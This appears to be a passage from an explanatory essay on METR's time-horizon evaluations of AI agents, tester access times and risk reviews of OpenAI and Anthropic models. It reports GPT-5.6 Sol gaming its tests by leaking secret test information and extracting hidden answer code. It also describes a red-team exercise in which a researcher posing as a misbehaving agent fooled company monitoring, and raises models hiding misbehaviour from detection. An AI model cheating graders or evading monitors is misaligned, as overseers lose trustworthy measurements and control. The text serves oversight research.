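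METR had made nearly the same prediction about o1-preview, but only OpenAI could retrain that model, whereas anyone with enough computing power could retrain R1. Mowshowitz had worried in September about downloadable models gaining new abilities after release, and within half a year that worry applied to a model at o1-preview's level.

R1 also shows that training a model to reason doesn't necessarily make it a good agent. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that doesn't reason at length, reached almost 33 minutes, and R1 improved on that by only about two. The gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview was much larger.

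### The time horizon

Kwa and colleagues turned such minutes into a formal measure. For each agent, they fitted a curve that predicts its chance of completing a task from the time the task takes people:

*p* = σ((log *h* − log *t*) · β)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human working time and *h* is the agent's time horizon. β controls how fast *p* falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithms cancel and *p* is 50%.

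A hypothetical agent with a horizon of 30 minutes and a β of 0.86, using natural logarithms, has an 80% chance of completing a six-minute task, 23% for a two-hour task and 8% for an eight-hour task. It will sometimes complete a task that takes a person a full workday, yet fail one that takes five minutes. This rate of decline is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%.

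METR used 170 tasks, including the seven from RE-Bench, and ran each agent about eight times on each task. A task's human time is usually the geometric mean of the times of successful human attempts. Partial progress doesn't count. On an RE-Bench task, an agent succeeds only if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours, so it can make real progress, as o1-preview did in September, and still fail. METR also continued to treat o1-preview differently from most models. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, it slightly modified its usual scaffold for o1-preview and o1.

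In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR has put GPT-4o's horizon at between five and nine minutes, depending on the tasks and software it used. Most of the gap between that and o1-preview's horizon of about half an hour falls in the range where difficulty hardly rises, so o1-preview's gain in ability over GPT-4o may be smaller than the difference in minutes implies.

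The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 30-minute horizon could really be 13 or 69 minutes. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time, which measures the rate of progress, changed by less than 10% in every variation.

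METR's own revision had a similar result. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models (METR, 2026). It also ran o1-preview on the new tasks before OpenAI retired the model. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimate for the 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about seven months, but for models since 2023 it fell from 165 days to 131.

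o1-preview's successors soon left it behind. OpenAI's o3, released seven months later, had a horizon of 94 minutes on the original suite and 121 on the new one. By early 2026 the leading models were approaching the limit of what the suite could measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the exact number literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and METR often had to estimate how long people would need for them. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

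METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented new evidence in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and warned in the title that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, models had to design evaluations for METR in one new task, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures are very different from o1-preview's trouble with tools and error messages.

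### More time, but not for everyone

METR got more time with some later models than it had with o1-preview. The figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list of publicly stated access times that miclchen compiled with an AI model and spot-checked.

| Model | Release | METR's time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 6 days |
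| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Mostly a single week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days, with an earlier version |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Two weeks |

The two figures for o3 and o4-mini agree if OpenAI counted working days. For GPT-5, METR received a first version on 10 July and shared preliminary results on 1 August, which gave OpenAI six days to consider them before it released the model on 7 August. For o1-preview, OpenAI had three days between the end of METR's tests and the release.

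Even two or three weeks is short. METR says that measuring a time horizon takes at least one to two weeks, because it has to choose a scaffold, fix spurious failures, repeat runs that break and check for cheating. By that standard, six days with o1-preview would not have been enough for one routine measurement. Under the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks, about four times as long as METR had o1-preview.

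Other testers have had less time than METR, even with recent models. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of the same model because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long. Declining was better than offering a hurried reassurance, though it left the public without Apollo's view.

### From test scores to arguments about risk

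METR also asked a broader question in evaluating GPT-5 than it had with o1-preview. According to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, METR assessed the model's potential to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, by copying itself and operating outside human control, or by strategically sabotaging people's work. METR used GPT-5's time horizon, about two hours and 17 minutes, as evidence in that assessment, and no longer mainly to rank the model against others.

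By June 2026 METR had much better access to OpenAI's models. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual restrictions), and access to the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up Codex, its own coding scaffold, and answered METR's questions about risk. A railfree version and a scaffold guide would have been especially useful in 2024. A version without refusals removes one cause of spurious failures, and with the company's own scaffold, evaluators don't have to work out how a new model works best with tools. METR's list of what it received doesn't include fine-tuning.

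Better access didn't produce a reliable score, because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in an intermediate submission that revealed information about a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same simple scaffold, and the time horizon depended on what it did with those runs:

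| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, which matter most for a strong model. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

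METR had to decide which of o1-preview's failures were weak evidence of the model's ability. It later had to make the same judgement about GPT-5.6 Sol's successes, because a model that breaks into the grader shows some skill, but not the skill the task is meant to measure.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This is closer to an upper bound than anything METR offered for o1-preview. However, it relies partly on information from the company being evaluated, and predictions based on a trend are unreliable for the first model that departs from it.

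OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. METR said that the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

Some of the misbehaviour reassured METR, because if OpenAI could detect and report a model's open cheating, it would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies. A future model that seemed better behaved might worry METR more, since it could have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that tests before release cannot determine whether this has happened, because evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

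METR has tried that kind of work at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage. One of METR's researchers later spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI agent, as METR (2026) described in a June progress report. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. METR also concluded that such an attack would be very hard for current models.

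In autumn 2026, METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, with very different levels of access. For the section on automated research, Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

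The October review, on misalignment, was lighter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback and kept all its conclusions. The reviewers had taken on the work before Anthropic published an update on independent evaluators, and they did not have the access described there. They expected different terms to govern future reviews.
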